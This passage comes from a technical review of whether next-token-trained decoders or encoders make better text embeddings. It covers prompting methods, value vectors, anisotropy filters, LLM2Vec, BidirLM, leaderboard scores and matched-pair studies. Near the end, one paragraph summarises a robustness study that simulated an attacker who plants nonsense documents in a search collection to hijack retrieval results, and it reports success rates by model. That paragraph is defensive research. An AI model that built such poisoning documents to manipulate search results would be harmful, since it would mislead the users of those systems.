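| One-word prompt, forward and reversed averaged | 78.69 |
| Longer one-word prompt, forward and reversed averaged | 79.85 |

All of these vectors come from layer 27 of 32, so reading an earlier layer was not enough for a good embedding. The prompt made a much larger difference, mainly at the last token. Averaging all the tokens of the prompted text gave only 51.51. The best layer was also later than in Skean and colleagues' tests. With one-word prompts, the second-to-last layer was the best or close to it in three decoders, and only the last layer was consistently poor.

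*ReverseEOL* also tested whether the gain came just from averaging two embeddings. Combining PromptEOL with a second forward prompt scored 76.79, slightly worse than the second prompt alone, at 77.23. Adding the reversed embedding to PromptEOL raised its score by 3.81 points. This supports the idea that one-way attention keeps useful context out of the forward embedding. On a wider set of MTEB tasks, reversal raised PromptEOL's average from 44.57 to 49.91. Reversal takes about twice as long as a single prompt, while MetaEOL takes about eight times as long.

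With the prompt, embeddings of sentences whose words have been shuffled score much higher on STS than embeddings made by ordinary averaging from the same sentences in their proper order. A model can evidently do fairly well on these datasets by identifying the important words, without working out who did what to whom. High STS scores from prompting may therefore overstate how much of a sentence's meaning the vector contains.

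Prompting changes what the model computes as well as where the embedding is read. A good result therefore shows that the model can summarise a sentence on request, but not that a usable summary was already present without the prompt. Attention values are a better test of whether it was, because they need no prompt.

### Attention values

Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM-based Embeddings*, propose averaging the value vectors, the vectors that attention passes from one token to another. For token *n* in layer *l*, the value is

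$$v_n^l=\mathrm{LN}(x_n^{l-1})\,W_V^l$$

Here LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's hidden state to a standard size, and *W*ᵥ is a matrix learned in pre-training. The sentence embedding is the average of the values over all *N* tokens and a chosen set of layers *S*:

$$e_{\text{value}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}v_n^l$$

The argument for using values is that later tokens receive earlier text only through them, so training should favor values that carry information relevant to the rest of the text. If a sentence's meaning is reflected in how people continue it, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the values are a natural place to look for that meaning.

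They tested this on long documents from LongBench v2. They cut each document at a random point in its middle half and embedded the two parts separately. At every layer, they checked whether the first part's embedding was closest to that of its own continuation. The value vectors improved steadily with depth. The hidden states did better only in the earliest layers, then got much worse and recovered only partly.

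This fits the argument, but the test does not measure meaning alone. Two halves of a document usually share names and technical terms, so a method can match them by vocabulary. Hidden states from the earliest layers, which are still close to static word embeddings, get good results, which suggests that shared words help.

The next-token prediction test in the previous section also included values. For the next token, their mean reciprocal rank was about 0.5, lower than that of the last hidden state, but for the two tokens after that it was higher by roughly 0.10 to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues' test, however, takes the attention weights from the later position, so an embedding made from the original text alone would not have access to those weights.

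The most useful evidence comes from the 14 embedding tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose the layers on separate data, so the test results could not influence the choice. Each of the first two columns in the table below is an average over three datasets.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, STS | LLaMA-2 7B, retrieval | LLaMA-2 7B, all 14 | Qwen-3 8B, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, last token | 53.05 | 5.91 | 33.05 | 23.93 |
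| Last layer, weighted mean | 59.81 | 26.20 | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Hidden states, chosen layers | 34.32 | 16.43 | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Values, same layers | 66.77 | 42.08 | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| PromptEOL | 76.27 | 17.47 | 43.55 | 41.77 |
| MetaEOL | 78.68 | 26.25 | 50.83 | 52.72 |
| Attention output with a forecasting prompt | 76.09 | 38.80 | 54.98 | 56.84 |

Values scored about 19 points higher than hidden states from the same layers in both models. Using earlier layers alone did not reliably help, since they did better than the last layer's weighted mean in Qwen-3 but worse in LLaMA-2. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer, because the weighted mean also gives later tokens more weight.

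The best place to read also depends on the task. PromptEOL is almost 10 points better than values on STS but almost 25 points worse on retrieval. The method in the last row combines the two ideas by prompting the model to predict the following tokens "in one word" and taking the attention output at the last token, which is a weighted sum of all the tokens' values, passed through the layer's output matrix. It has the best overall average for both models and avoids most of PromptEOL's weakness on retrieval.

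The success of values does not mean that they contain information missing from the hidden states. Since the matrix is the same for every token, averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives the same result:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{LN}(x_n^{l-1})\,W_V^l=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{LN}(x_n^{l-1})\right)W_V^l$$

In each layer, the value embedding is therefore an average of normalised hidden states multiplied by a fixed matrix. In Qwen-3, this matrix reduces 4,096 numbers to 1,024. The multiplication can only discard information or change how much each direction counts towards cosine similarity, yet the scores rise sharply.

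Normalisation probably explains only a small part of the gain. Queries and keys also come from normalised hidden states multiplied by learned matrices, but averaging them gave LLaMA-2 only about 37 points over the 14 tasks, compared with 50.94 for values. As the model learns during pre-training which content to pass between tokens, it also seems to learn which directions are useful for comparing texts. This is good evidence that much of the meaning is present in the hidden states but an ordinary cosine gives too much weight to other things.

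Zhang and colleagues tested only decoders. Encoders use values in the same way, and their tokens pass information in both directions, so the same change might improve raw encoder embeddings too. The result therefore shows that the usual way of reading decoders underestimates them, but not that decoders match encoders when researchers read both well.

### A narrow cone of vectors

Anisotropy, the crowding of raw vectors into a narrow cone, is another reason why a cosine can hide meaning. Suppose each text's vector is a common vector *c* plus an individual part *r* of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between two texts is then

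$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{\|c\|^2+r_i\cdot r_j}{\|c\|^2+1}$$

If *c* has length 3, two texts whose individual parts have nothing in common have a cosine of 0.9, and two whose individual parts are identical have a cosine of 1. The range is narrow, but the order is correct, so this kind of crowding would not lower an STS score.

The common part can distort similarity rankings when it is larger in some texts than in others. Let the first number in each vector be the common part, and take a sentence (3, 1, 0), its paraphrase (1, 1, 0) and an unrelated sentence (3, 0, 1). The sentence has a cosine of 0.89 with its paraphrase and 0.90 with the unrelated sentence, so the unrelated sentence ranks first. Without the first number, the cosines are 1 and 0, and the paraphrase ranks first.

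Researchers disagree about why the cone forms. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that attributes it to the training objective, the uneven frequency of words, or self-attention. If self-attention is the cause, encoders should have the problem too, and raw BERT does have it.

Bernas and colleagues tracked each token's static embedding through training to see how its movement related to word frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. In two sizes of the encoder EuroBERT, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Masked training may explain the difference, but EuroBERT's developers also balanced its training data across languages. Because the study measured the movement of static embeddings, it provides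 little direct evidence about how crowded sentence vectors are.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found a more direct connection between text embeddings and frequent words by comparing the embeddings with each token's unembedding vector. For a passage about reading a model's internal activations, the closest tokens in Llama 3.1 included "the", "a", "in" and "that", which indicate almost nothing about the passage's subject.

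They then looked for the directions responsible. First, they estimated an "average token" vector, whose scores for the vocabulary match the frequencies of words in a large collection of text as closely as possible. If *p̂* contains those frequencies and *W* is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, the vector is

$$\hat h=\log(\hat p)\,(W^{\top})^{+}$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the best approximate solution when no exact one exists. Next, they split the matrix by singular value decomposition:

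$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly a step along each direction changes the token scores. Wu and colleagues removed each direction in turn from the average-token vector and recorded how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The scores changed most when they removed the directions with the largest and the smallest singular values.

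Their method, EmbedFilter, keeps only the directions in between:

$$\tilde e=e\,V_{\text{mid}}V_{\text{mid}}^{\top}$$

The filter needs no training or example texts. Multiplying by *V*ₘᵢ𝒹 alone gives the same cosines with a smaller embedding, half the original size if half of the directions are kept. After filtering, the tokens closest to the example passage in Llama included "activations" and "representations".

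| Model and method | MTEB average before | After keeping half the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PromptEOL | 50.07 | 54.57 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, echo | 46.03 | 52.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PromptEOL | 55.13 | 56.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, echo | 53.52 | 57.70 |
| Mistral 7B, PromptEOL | 49.47 | 51.50 |
| Mistral 7B, echo | 53.21 | 56.10 |

These averages cover 49 datasets. Retrieval improved most in several cases, and Llama's echo embeddings rose from 30.14 to 39.21 on it.

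Wu and colleagues ran several checks on Qwen2.5 with PromptEOL. Keeping a random half of the numbers in each vector lowered the average score slightly, to 49.27, so having fewer numbers does not help in itself. Removing the half of the directions with the smallest singular values raised the average to 53.19, while removing the half with the largest lowered it to 47.53. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the small singular values. A vector can have a large component in a direction with a small singular value with little effect on the model's predictions, but that component still counts fully towards the cosine. The next-token loss therefore does little to constrain these components.

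The explanation based on frequent words is less certain than the improvement. Whitening, an older method that evens out the spread of a sample of embeddings, raised the same average to 53.04 without using word frequencies. A general correction for crowding can therefore produce about two-thirds of the gain. Researchers originally used whitening on BERT, an encoder, which is another sign that encoders also need such corrections.

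### How far trained embeddings remain ahead

If the meaning is present and the only problem is how to read it, the best training-free embeddings should come close to contrastively trained ones. Zhang and colleagues' June 2026 results allow a comparison of the two on the same 14 tasks. The team trained each decoder on about a million examples, once with averaged hidden states from the last layer and once with averaged values.

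| | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, weighted mean, no training | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Best training-free method in their tests | 54.98 | 56.84 |
| Last layer, mean, after contrastive training | 61.28 | 61.42 |
| Values, after the same training | 62.14 | 60.79 |
| Existing embedding model | 66.11 (LLM2Vec) | 72.97 (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |

A better readout closes about 70% of the gap between the raw weighted mean and the paper's own trained model for LLaMA-2, and about 86% for Qwen-3. It leaves a much larger gap to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which had far more training data and engineering. The choice of which vector to read also matters little after training. The advantage of value vectors shrinks to less than a point in LLaMA-2 and disappears in Qwen-3, so contrastive training appears to move the useful information into whichever vector it trains.

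The pattern on STS is similar. *Following the Autoregressive Nature of LLM Embeddings via Compression and Alignment* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collects scores for LLaMA-2 7B on seven datasets. MetaEOL scored 75.96. GenEOL, which has another model write up to 32 variants of each sentence and averages their embeddings, scored 78.99. LLM2Vec scored 75.92 after contrastive training without labelled pairs and 85.28 with them. An ordinary contrastive model that Deng and colleagues trained on only 50,000 labelled examples scored 84.24.

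So prompting can match contrastive training that uses no labels, and most of the remaining gap on STS appears when training includes labelled examples. Those examples define what counts as similar for a particular purpose. "The dog is asleep" and "The dog is awake" share a subject and most of their words, but a training set can label them as a contradiction. For a search engine, a question should be close to its answer even though the two do not mean the same thing. A model may represent all these differences without its cosine similarities reflecting the ones that matter for the task. Part of the gap therefore comes from missing information about the task, which no choice of layer or vector could supply.

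The small amount of data needed also suggests that contrastive training mostly rearranges what the model learned in pre-training. Okada and colleagues saw STS scores jump within the first 100 training steps. But this training usually changes weights throughout the model, so it could also improve how the model combines words into a sentence meaning. A stricter test would freeze the decoder and train only a linear map on its vectors. If that closed the gap with encoder models, the vectors already contained the meaning in a form that a linear map could recover. Otherwise, the decoder had to learn to compute something new.

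## The case that pre-training scale and later adaptation matter more

*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) tested the word vectors of several frozen language models by training only a linear classifier on them. In labelling parts of speech, a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters, its causal mask still in place, scored 90.9, while DeBERTa-v3-large, then the leading encoder, scored 86.5. The decoder also did better at recognising names (96.1 to 95.0) and very slightly better at splitting sentences into phrases (86.1 to 85.7). Labelling words differs from comparing sentences, but next-token training clearly doesn't stop a decoder from having more useful word vectors than a good encoder. BehnamGhader and colleagues weren't surprised, because the decoder was much larger and had learned from more text.

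People who think scale matters most can accept that next-token training weakens embeddings. They argue that large decoders learn enough in pre-training to outperform encoders anyway, and that a little further training removes most of the weakness. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen3 Embedding models, credit the progress of decoder-based embeddings to the "richer world knowledge, text understanding, and reasoning abilities" of large models.

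### Converting a decoder with LLM2Vec

LLM2Vec, the recipe that much later work starts from, turns a decoder into an embedding model in three steps:

1. Remove the causal mask.
2. Train the model on masked next-token prediction (MNTP), which teaches it to use the words that it can now see.
3. Train it contrastively with the label-free version of SimCSE.

MNTP hides some tokens and has the model restore them, as masked language modelling does. The difference is that the prediction for a hidden token comes from the position before it:

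$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MNTP}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p_{i-1}(x_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the probability that the model computes from the hidden state at position *i* − 1. If "early" is masked in "The early bird catches worms", the model predicts it from the hidden state of "The", which can now include information from "bird catches worms". A decoder already predicts each token from the position before it, so MNTP keeps that position and changes which tokens the model can attend to.

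For a model with seven billion parameters, MNTP took 100 minutes on one GPU and the contrastive step three hours. BehnamGhader and colleagues used only English Wikipedia for both steps because the decoders had almost certainly seen it in pre-training. If embeddings improve after a few hours on familiar text, the model has probably learned how to use later words and form a sentence vector, rather than many new facts.

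The table gives average scores on 15 MTEB tasks. The rows with the mask kept use a weighted mean, which works best for those models, and the other rows use a plain mean.

| Training | S-LLaMA 1.3B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 34.99 | 47.85 | 44.01 |
| Mask removed | 30.26 | 38.22 | 50.07 |
| Mask removed, then MNTP | 42.10 | 48.00 | 53.89 |
| Mask removed, MNTP, then contrastive | 52.40 | 58.97 | 60.50 |
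| Mask kept, contrastive only | 47.13 | 53.55 | 53.95 |
| Mask removed, contrastive only | 44.46 | 44.13 | 60.29 |

Contrastive training with the mask kept produced between half and 70% of the total gain. For the Llama models, the other two steps, removing the mask and training with MNTP, are worth doing only together. Removing the mask lowered LLaMA-2's score by almost 10 points, and MNTP only just made up the loss. But after contrastive training, the version with both steps scored 5 points higher than the version that kept the mask, and 15 points higher than the one that removed the mask but skipped MNTP. Mistral did almost as well without MNTP, and BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that its developers had used some two-way attention in pre-training.

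They also checked whether the converted models use later words, with Springer and colleagues' test sentences, which share an opening but differ in their endings. A decoder with a causal mask gives the opening the same vectors in every sentence. After the first two steps, S-LLaMA's vectors for the opening were clearly more similar between a sentence and its paraphrase than between the sentence and a distractor, so these vectors contained information about the ending.

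On the full English MTEB, the converted models averaged 49.42, 55.36 and 56.80, in the order of the table, while BERT with the same kind of contrastive training averaged 45.45. The two larger decoders had their biggest lead in retrieval, where Mistral scored 38.05 and BERT 20.29. On STS, Mistral led by only 4 points, and BERT beat S-LLaMA by almost 3 despite being far smaller. We would expect roughly this pattern if the decoders' advantage comes from knowledge, since matching a question to a page often takes knowledge of the subject, while many STS pairs can be judged from little more than their wording.

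Converting the decoder matters much less when it is then trained on labelled pairs. When BehnamGhader and colleagues trained on about 1.5 million public examples, removing the mask and adding MNTP raised LLaMA-2's score from 62.96 to 64.14 and Mistral's from 63.20 to 64.80. BGE-large, an encoder with about 335 million parameters, scored 64.23, so Mistral beat it by only about half a point despite being roughly 20 times larger. The decoders' main advantage here was that they needed only 1,000 steps of labelled training, while small encoders like BGE reach such scores through long, compute-intensive contrastive training.

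### What developers do now

*BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers now skip the masked stage and go straight to contrastive training with far more data than LLM2Vec used.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models are the clearest example. They start from Qwen3 decoders of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and keep the causal mask. The first training stage used the 150 million pairs that a larger Qwen3 model wrote. To get varied queries, Zhang and colleagues gave that model a document and a description of a person who might search for it, and specified the query's type, length, difficulty and language. The second stage used only the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, about 12 million of them. Finally, the researchers merged several saved versions of the model into one.

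Their contrastive loss also guards against false non-matches. In a large batch, some texts treated as unrelated to a query will be good answers to it. The loss excludes any non-match whose similarity exceeds that of the true match by more than 0.1. For example, if the true match has a cosine similarity of 0.60, the loss excludes a supposed non-match at 0.75 but keeps one at 0.65.

*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes NVIDIA's retrievers for scanned pages and other visual documents. NVIDIA adapted them from Eagle 2 and Qwen3-VL, decoders that take images as well as text, and replaced their causal attention with two-way attention. The paper reports a substantial improvement from this change. These retrievers keep one vector per token instead of pooling them, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary single-vector embeddings. Google also uses two-way attention in its small open model,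 EmbeddingGemma. For its larger commercial model, Gemini Embedding, Google used language models to write or filter training data. Tencent's KaLM-Gemma3-12B starts from a Gemma 3 decoder with almost 12 billion parameters. An earlier KaLM training collection combined 62 datasets for retrieval, similarity and classification.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the decoder's causal attention mask. *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (2024) argues for keeping it, because two-way attention doesn't match how the decoder was pre-trained and could damage its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Models with and without the mask have reached the top of the embedding rankings.

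### BidirLM and the value of the masked stage

Boizard and colleagues tested whether skipping the masked stage is a mistake. They criticise LLM2Vec for not separating the effects of two-way attention, masked training and contrastive training, which is a little unfair because the table above does separate them, though only for training without labels. Their own experiments are broader. They made four variants of two small decoders, Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B: one with only the causal mask removed, one with MNTP on 10 billion tokens, one with contrastive training on three million examples, and one with MNTP followed by contrastive training. They tested the models both as ready-made embeddings and after fine-tuning all the weights for a particular task.

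Removing the causal mask without further adaptation improved retrieval and word labelling but lowered scores on XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and Seahorse (rating summaries). After adaptation with masked next-token prediction (MNTP), both models scored higher on these two tasks than the original decoders. Gemma gained 0.8 points on XNLI and 9.0 on Seahorse, and Qwen gained 2.7 and 8.4.

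Contrastive training beat MNTP by more than 13 points on MTEB but did worse on XNLI and Seahorse after fine-tuning. MNTP followed by contrastive training matched or beat either one alone on every task. Contrastive training therefore provides most of the benefit for someone who only wants ready-made embeddings, which explains how the Qwen3 Embedding models can do so well without a masked stage. MNTP is more valuable for a model that people will fine-tune. Every experiment used a single random seed, so a difference as small as Gemma's 0.8 points could be due to chance.

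MNTP also had a higher average score than ordinary masked language modelling, which predicts each hidden token from its own position. This held for both decoders at every masking rate from 10% to 40%. MNTP worked best with 30% of tokens hidden for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, while masked language modelling usually worked best at 20% or 30%.

Longer adaptation can destroy some of the knowledge that makes decoders attractive. When Boizard and colleagues extended MNTP from 10 to 30 billion tokens of English, Gemma lost 7 points on Arabic retrieval and 2 on XNLI, and Qwen lost 2 on code search and 1.5 on checking mathematical reasoning. They found two remedies. One is to average the adapted weights with the original ones:

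$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}+r\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

The best results came near *r* = 0.5. Adaptation had changed the weights only slightly, which may explain why averaging a model with two-way attention and one trained with a causal mask works. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights was 0.97 for Qwen and 0.78 for Gemma. The other remedy is to replace part of the English text with other languages, mathematics and code. The benefit levelled off once these made up 20–30% of the mix. Using both remedies gave the best results overall, including a gain of up to 11 points on code for Gemma.

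Averaging can also add skills from other models with the same ancestor. Boizard and colleagues averaged their Qwen encoder with Qwen3Guard, a decoder that Alibaba had trained to recognise unsafe text. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the result beat all their other versions by more than a point on average, and it had reached 93% of its best performance after 80 examples. Averaging with a vision model and a speech model worked too. On a task with spoken questions, the merged model beat the speech model alone by more than 15 points and the text encoder alone by more than 19. But uneven mixtures, such as 25% and 75%, did badly when the models handled different kinds of input.

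For the final BidirLM models, Boizard and colleagues applied the full recipe to four decoders with 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters, ending with contrastive training on 10 million pairs. They compared these with recent encoders on a version of XTREME, a set of multilingual fine-tuning tasks. The smallest BidirLM model matched the encoder mmBERT-base with 10% fewer parameters, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model beat EuroBERT-610m, an encoder of similar size, by more than a point. Parameter count can't explain these results, so they are better evidence for adapted decoders than a comparison with BERT. However, the results could reflect differences in pre-training data, since the Qwen3 decoders were trained on 36 trillion tokens.

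### Scores by size

The table gives average scores on the multilingual version of MTEB, which has 131 tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected or measured their scores in June 2025, and Boizard and colleagues took theirs from the 30 March 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | Parameters | Pre-trained as | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM-Gemma3-12B | 11.8 billion | decoder | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 billion | decoder | 70.6 |
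| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 4 billion | decoder | 69.5 |
| Gemini Embedding | not public | decoder | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.6 billion | decoder | 64.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.6 billion | encoder | 63.2 |
| BidirLM-1.7B | 1.7 billion | decoder | 62.9 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 7 billion | decoder | 62.5 |
| BidirLM-1B | 1 billion | decoder | 62.1 |
| BidirLM-0.6B | 0.6 billion | decoder | 59.6 |
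| BGE-M3 | 0.6 billion | encoder | 59.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 7 billion | decoder | 56.3 |
| BidirLM-270M | 0.27 billion | decoder | 55.5 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.14 billion | encoder | 45.7 |

Adapted decoders hold all the top places on the leaderboard, where KaLM-Gemma3-12B ranked first in March 2026. At 0.6 billion parameters, however, the best decoder is only about a point ahead of multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which Microsoft researchers built on the encoder XLM-RoBERTa. The Microsoft model also beats two decoders with seven billion parameters each.

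These scores show that next-token pre-training does not prevent a model from producing excellent embeddings. In practice, someone who wants the highest score and can run a large model will end up using an adapted decoder. However, the scores do not show whether the decoder's pre-training helped or hurt.

### Why the leaderboard cannot separate the causes

The largest models in the table are all decoders, and the encoders are all small. Suppose a model's score depends only on its family and its size:

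$$s=\mu+\alpha F+\beta L$$

Here *F* is 1 for a decoder and 0 for an encoder, and *L* is 1 for a large model and 0 for a small one. If small encoders score 60 and large decoders score 70, we learn only that α + β = 10. Being a decoder might add 10 points and size nothing, or being a decoder might lower the score by 2 points while size raises it by 12. To tell these apart, we would need a large encoder or a small decoder that was the same in every other way.

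Real models also differ in their pre-training text, their contrastive data and whether they learned from a stronger model. Some pairs in the table give an idea of how much these things matter:

- **Size.** Within the Qwen3 Embedding family, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds 6.3 points.
- **Embedding training.** Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BidirLM-0.6B come from the same size of Qwen3 decoder, but they differ by 4.7 points. They also treat the mask differently, and the model that keeps it has the higher score.
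- **Model generation.** On the English MTEB, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scores 70.70 and Alibaba's older gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scores 70.72, with more than ten times the parameters.
- **Language.** NV-Embed-v2 beats multilingual-e5-large-instruct by 4.3 points in English and loses to it by 6.9 on the multilingual benchmark.
- **Other kinds of input.** The 8-billion-parameter model in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), which also embeds images, scores 67.9, almost 3 points below the text-only model of the same size.

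Two adaptations of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differ more in score from each other than the better one does from the best encoder. A one-point gap between decoder and encoder models is therefore very weak evidence that either family gives better embeddings.

More pre-training text doesn't guarantee a much higher score either. BidirLM-1.7B comes from a decoder trained on 36 trillion tokens and BidirLM-1B from one trained on 2 trillion, yet BidirLM-1.7B scores only 0.8 points higher. The smaller decoder was also trained to imitate a stronger model's predictions (distillation), which may have made up for much of the difference in training text.

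Overlap between training data and the benchmark is another problem. By the leaderboard's estimate, 73% of its tasks are new to KaLM-Gemma3-12B, compared with 98% for BGE-M3 and 100% for the BidirLM models. Boizard and colleagues removed 13 groups of training datasets that overlapped with MTEB, which probably lowered their models' scores. They also note that a company adapting its own decoder may benefit from access to the original pre-training text. Alibaba had this advantage, since it generated its synthetic queries from documents in Qwen3's pre-training data.

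The 6-point gain within the Qwen3 Embedding family is still good evidence that larger decoders make better embeddings. But it doesn't show whether an encoder with the same number of parameters, text and contrastive training would do better still. Only experiments on pairs of models matched in these ways can show that.

### Robustness

A benchmark average can also hide how a model behaves with unusual queries. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) used 30 retrieval datasets to test six adapted decoders, two encoders and BM25, an older method that matches exact words. Three of the decoders were general-purpose, and three had extra training for queries that require reasoning.

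Averages over such a mixed collection depend heavily on which datasets are easy and which are large. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that gives each dataset and each query its own difficulty. Averaged over 11 types of task, the general-purpose decoders scored 48 to 49. The encoders BGE-M3 and Contriever scored 38 and 37, and BM25 scored 30.

Adaptation can greatly change how the same decoder performs. ReasonEmbed and Qwen3-Embedding-8B both come from Qwen3 8B, but on BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult reasoning queries, ReasonEmbed averaged 37.9 and Qwen3-Embedding 22.7. On the broader benchmark BEIR, ReasonEmbed averaged 48.3, below both Qwen3-Embedding (64.9) and BGE-M3 (50.3). Li and colleagues call this a "specialization tax", though their statistical model exaggerates it. The model estimates a score of 4.5 for ReasonEmbed on text from online communities, but ReasonEmbed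 scored at least 35 on all nine datasets in that category. One of those datasets, Quora, contains almost 90% of the category's queries, and ReasonEmbed did unusually badly on it compared with other models.

Li and colleagues then altered the queries. Misspelling one word lowered Contriever's score on the MS MARCO dataset by about 42% and BGE-M3's by 17%, but it lowered the general-purpose decoders' scores by only 6–12%. Two of the reasoning decoders lost about 27%, so large decoders aren't always robust to misspellings. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered every model's score by 22–27%. On one dataset, swapping two words hurt Contriever less than it hurt several decoders, possibly because Contriever has two-way attention. But removing the causal mask from a small Qwen3 model and retraining it didn't make it consistently more robust.

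Another experiment simulated an attacker who can see a model's weights and writes nonsense documents whose embeddings are close to those of many queries. With 50 such documents among the millions in the HotpotQA collection, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 99.5% of queries with Contriever, 55% with BGE-M3, 44% with the decoder Linq, 11% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and none with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. Contriever did so badly mainly because it ranks documents by dot product instead of cosine, so an attacker can succeed just by making a document's vector longer. That has little to do with its being an encoder.

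Across seven models, those whose embeddings were more crowded into a narrow cone were more sensitive to misspellings and synonyms, with correlations as high as 0.97. Li and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 model with a penalty on crowding, which cut the average cosine between documents from 0.80 to 0.14. Its retrieval score on the same dataset stayed at 35.5, and it became no more robust overall. Crowding may still help identify fragile embeddings, even if reducing it doesn't improve them.

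Li and colleagues conclude that neither parameter count nor the choice between encoder and decoder reliably predicts robustness. Their evidence is good for decoders, whose robustness varied widely, but weak for encoders, because they tested only two, with 110 and 561 million parameters, and compared them with decoders of 4 to 8 billion. Size clearly matters within the Qwen3 family, where the attack on HotpotQA succeeded for 25% of queries with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11% with the largest. Even the smaller model was more robust than BGE-M3, an encoder of about the same size, but BGE-M3 is more than a year older and had different training data.

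## Do encoders still win when data and model size are matched?

Three teams have trained encoders and decoders of the same size on the same text, which removes the main weakness of leaderboard comparisons. In all three studies, when both kinds of model start from random weights, encoders score higher on average, usually by a few points. The teams disagree about whether masked training can make a finished decoder as good as an encoder. This question matters more in practice, because many strong decoders already exist.

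Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models and fine-tuned them more than 15,000 times. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) released Ettin, six pairs of encoder and decoder models with far more pre-training than those 38. Okada and colleagues used much less pre-training text, but gave every model the full contrastive training used for real embedding models.

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Weller and colleagues | Okada and colleagues |
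|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 210 million to 1 billion | 17 million to 1 billion | 0.5 and 1 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 100 billion | 2 trillion (667 billion for the largest pair) | 10 or 20 billion |
| Main tests | fine-tuning on classification, word labelling, question answering and retrieval | fine-tuning on one retrieval and one classification dataset | embedding benchmarks in English and Japanese |

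### Matched pairs after fine-tuning

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained models with the same architecture on the same English text in the same order. At each size they trained one decoder and four encoders, each encoder with a different share of the tokens hidden (20%, 30%, 40% or 50%). They then fine-tuned all the weights for each task, using two-way attention for the decoders as well, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Each cell below gives the score of the encoder trained with 40% of tokens hidden, followed by the decoder's.

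| Task | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.89 / 82.80 | 87.00 / 83.58 | 88.23 / 82.68 |
| Question answering | 49.43 / 39.26 | 62.77 / 42.09 | 70.28 / 44.48 |
| Retrieval | 75.78 / 72.83 | 79.55 / 76.20 | 79.95 / 78.68 |
| Finding names in text | 92.13 / 92.18 | 92.21 / 92.69 | 92.51 / 92.46 |

The classification gap comes mostly from tasks with two sentences. At 1 billion parameters, the encoder and decoder are nearly level at judging whether a film review is positive (92.89 against 92.48). The encoder leads by 4 points at recognising duplicate questions and by 12.5 on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In both tasks the model reads the two sentences together, so the scores don't show how well it would do with a separate embedding of each.

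Retrieval is closer to the ordinary use of embeddings, and here the decoder almost catches up at the largest size. How close it gets depends on which encoder we compare it with. Against the one trained with 50% of tokens hidden, the gap only narrows from 4.2 points at the smallest size to 3.3 at the largest. At 1 billion parameters, most of the encoder's lead in the table comes from a dataset of long documents, and the decoder is slightly ahead on Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches.

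The decoder's half-point lead at finding names is also unreliable. It appears only at 610 million parameters, and the encoder trained with 20% of tokens hidden scores 92.79, slightly above the decoder. The two seem about equal on this task.

Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, so the decoders had little time to learn to use later words. Some of their deficit on MNLI may therefore come from switching to bidirectional attention so late, which Boizard and colleagues found to hurt this kind of task unless a masked training stage comes first. The retrieval test was also easier than a real search, because the collection contained only documents that people had labelled as relevant or irrelevant.

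Weller and colleagues' results support this reading of the MNLI gap. The encoder and decoder in each Ettin pair share the same architecture, data and training schedule, and differ only in their objective and attention mask. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned for up to four passes through MNLI, tried 160 combinations of settings per task and kept the best score. Their largest decoder trails the matching encoder by only 1.9 points on MNLI, while the decoder of similar size discussed above trails by 12.5. Longer pre-training probably also helped narrow the gap.

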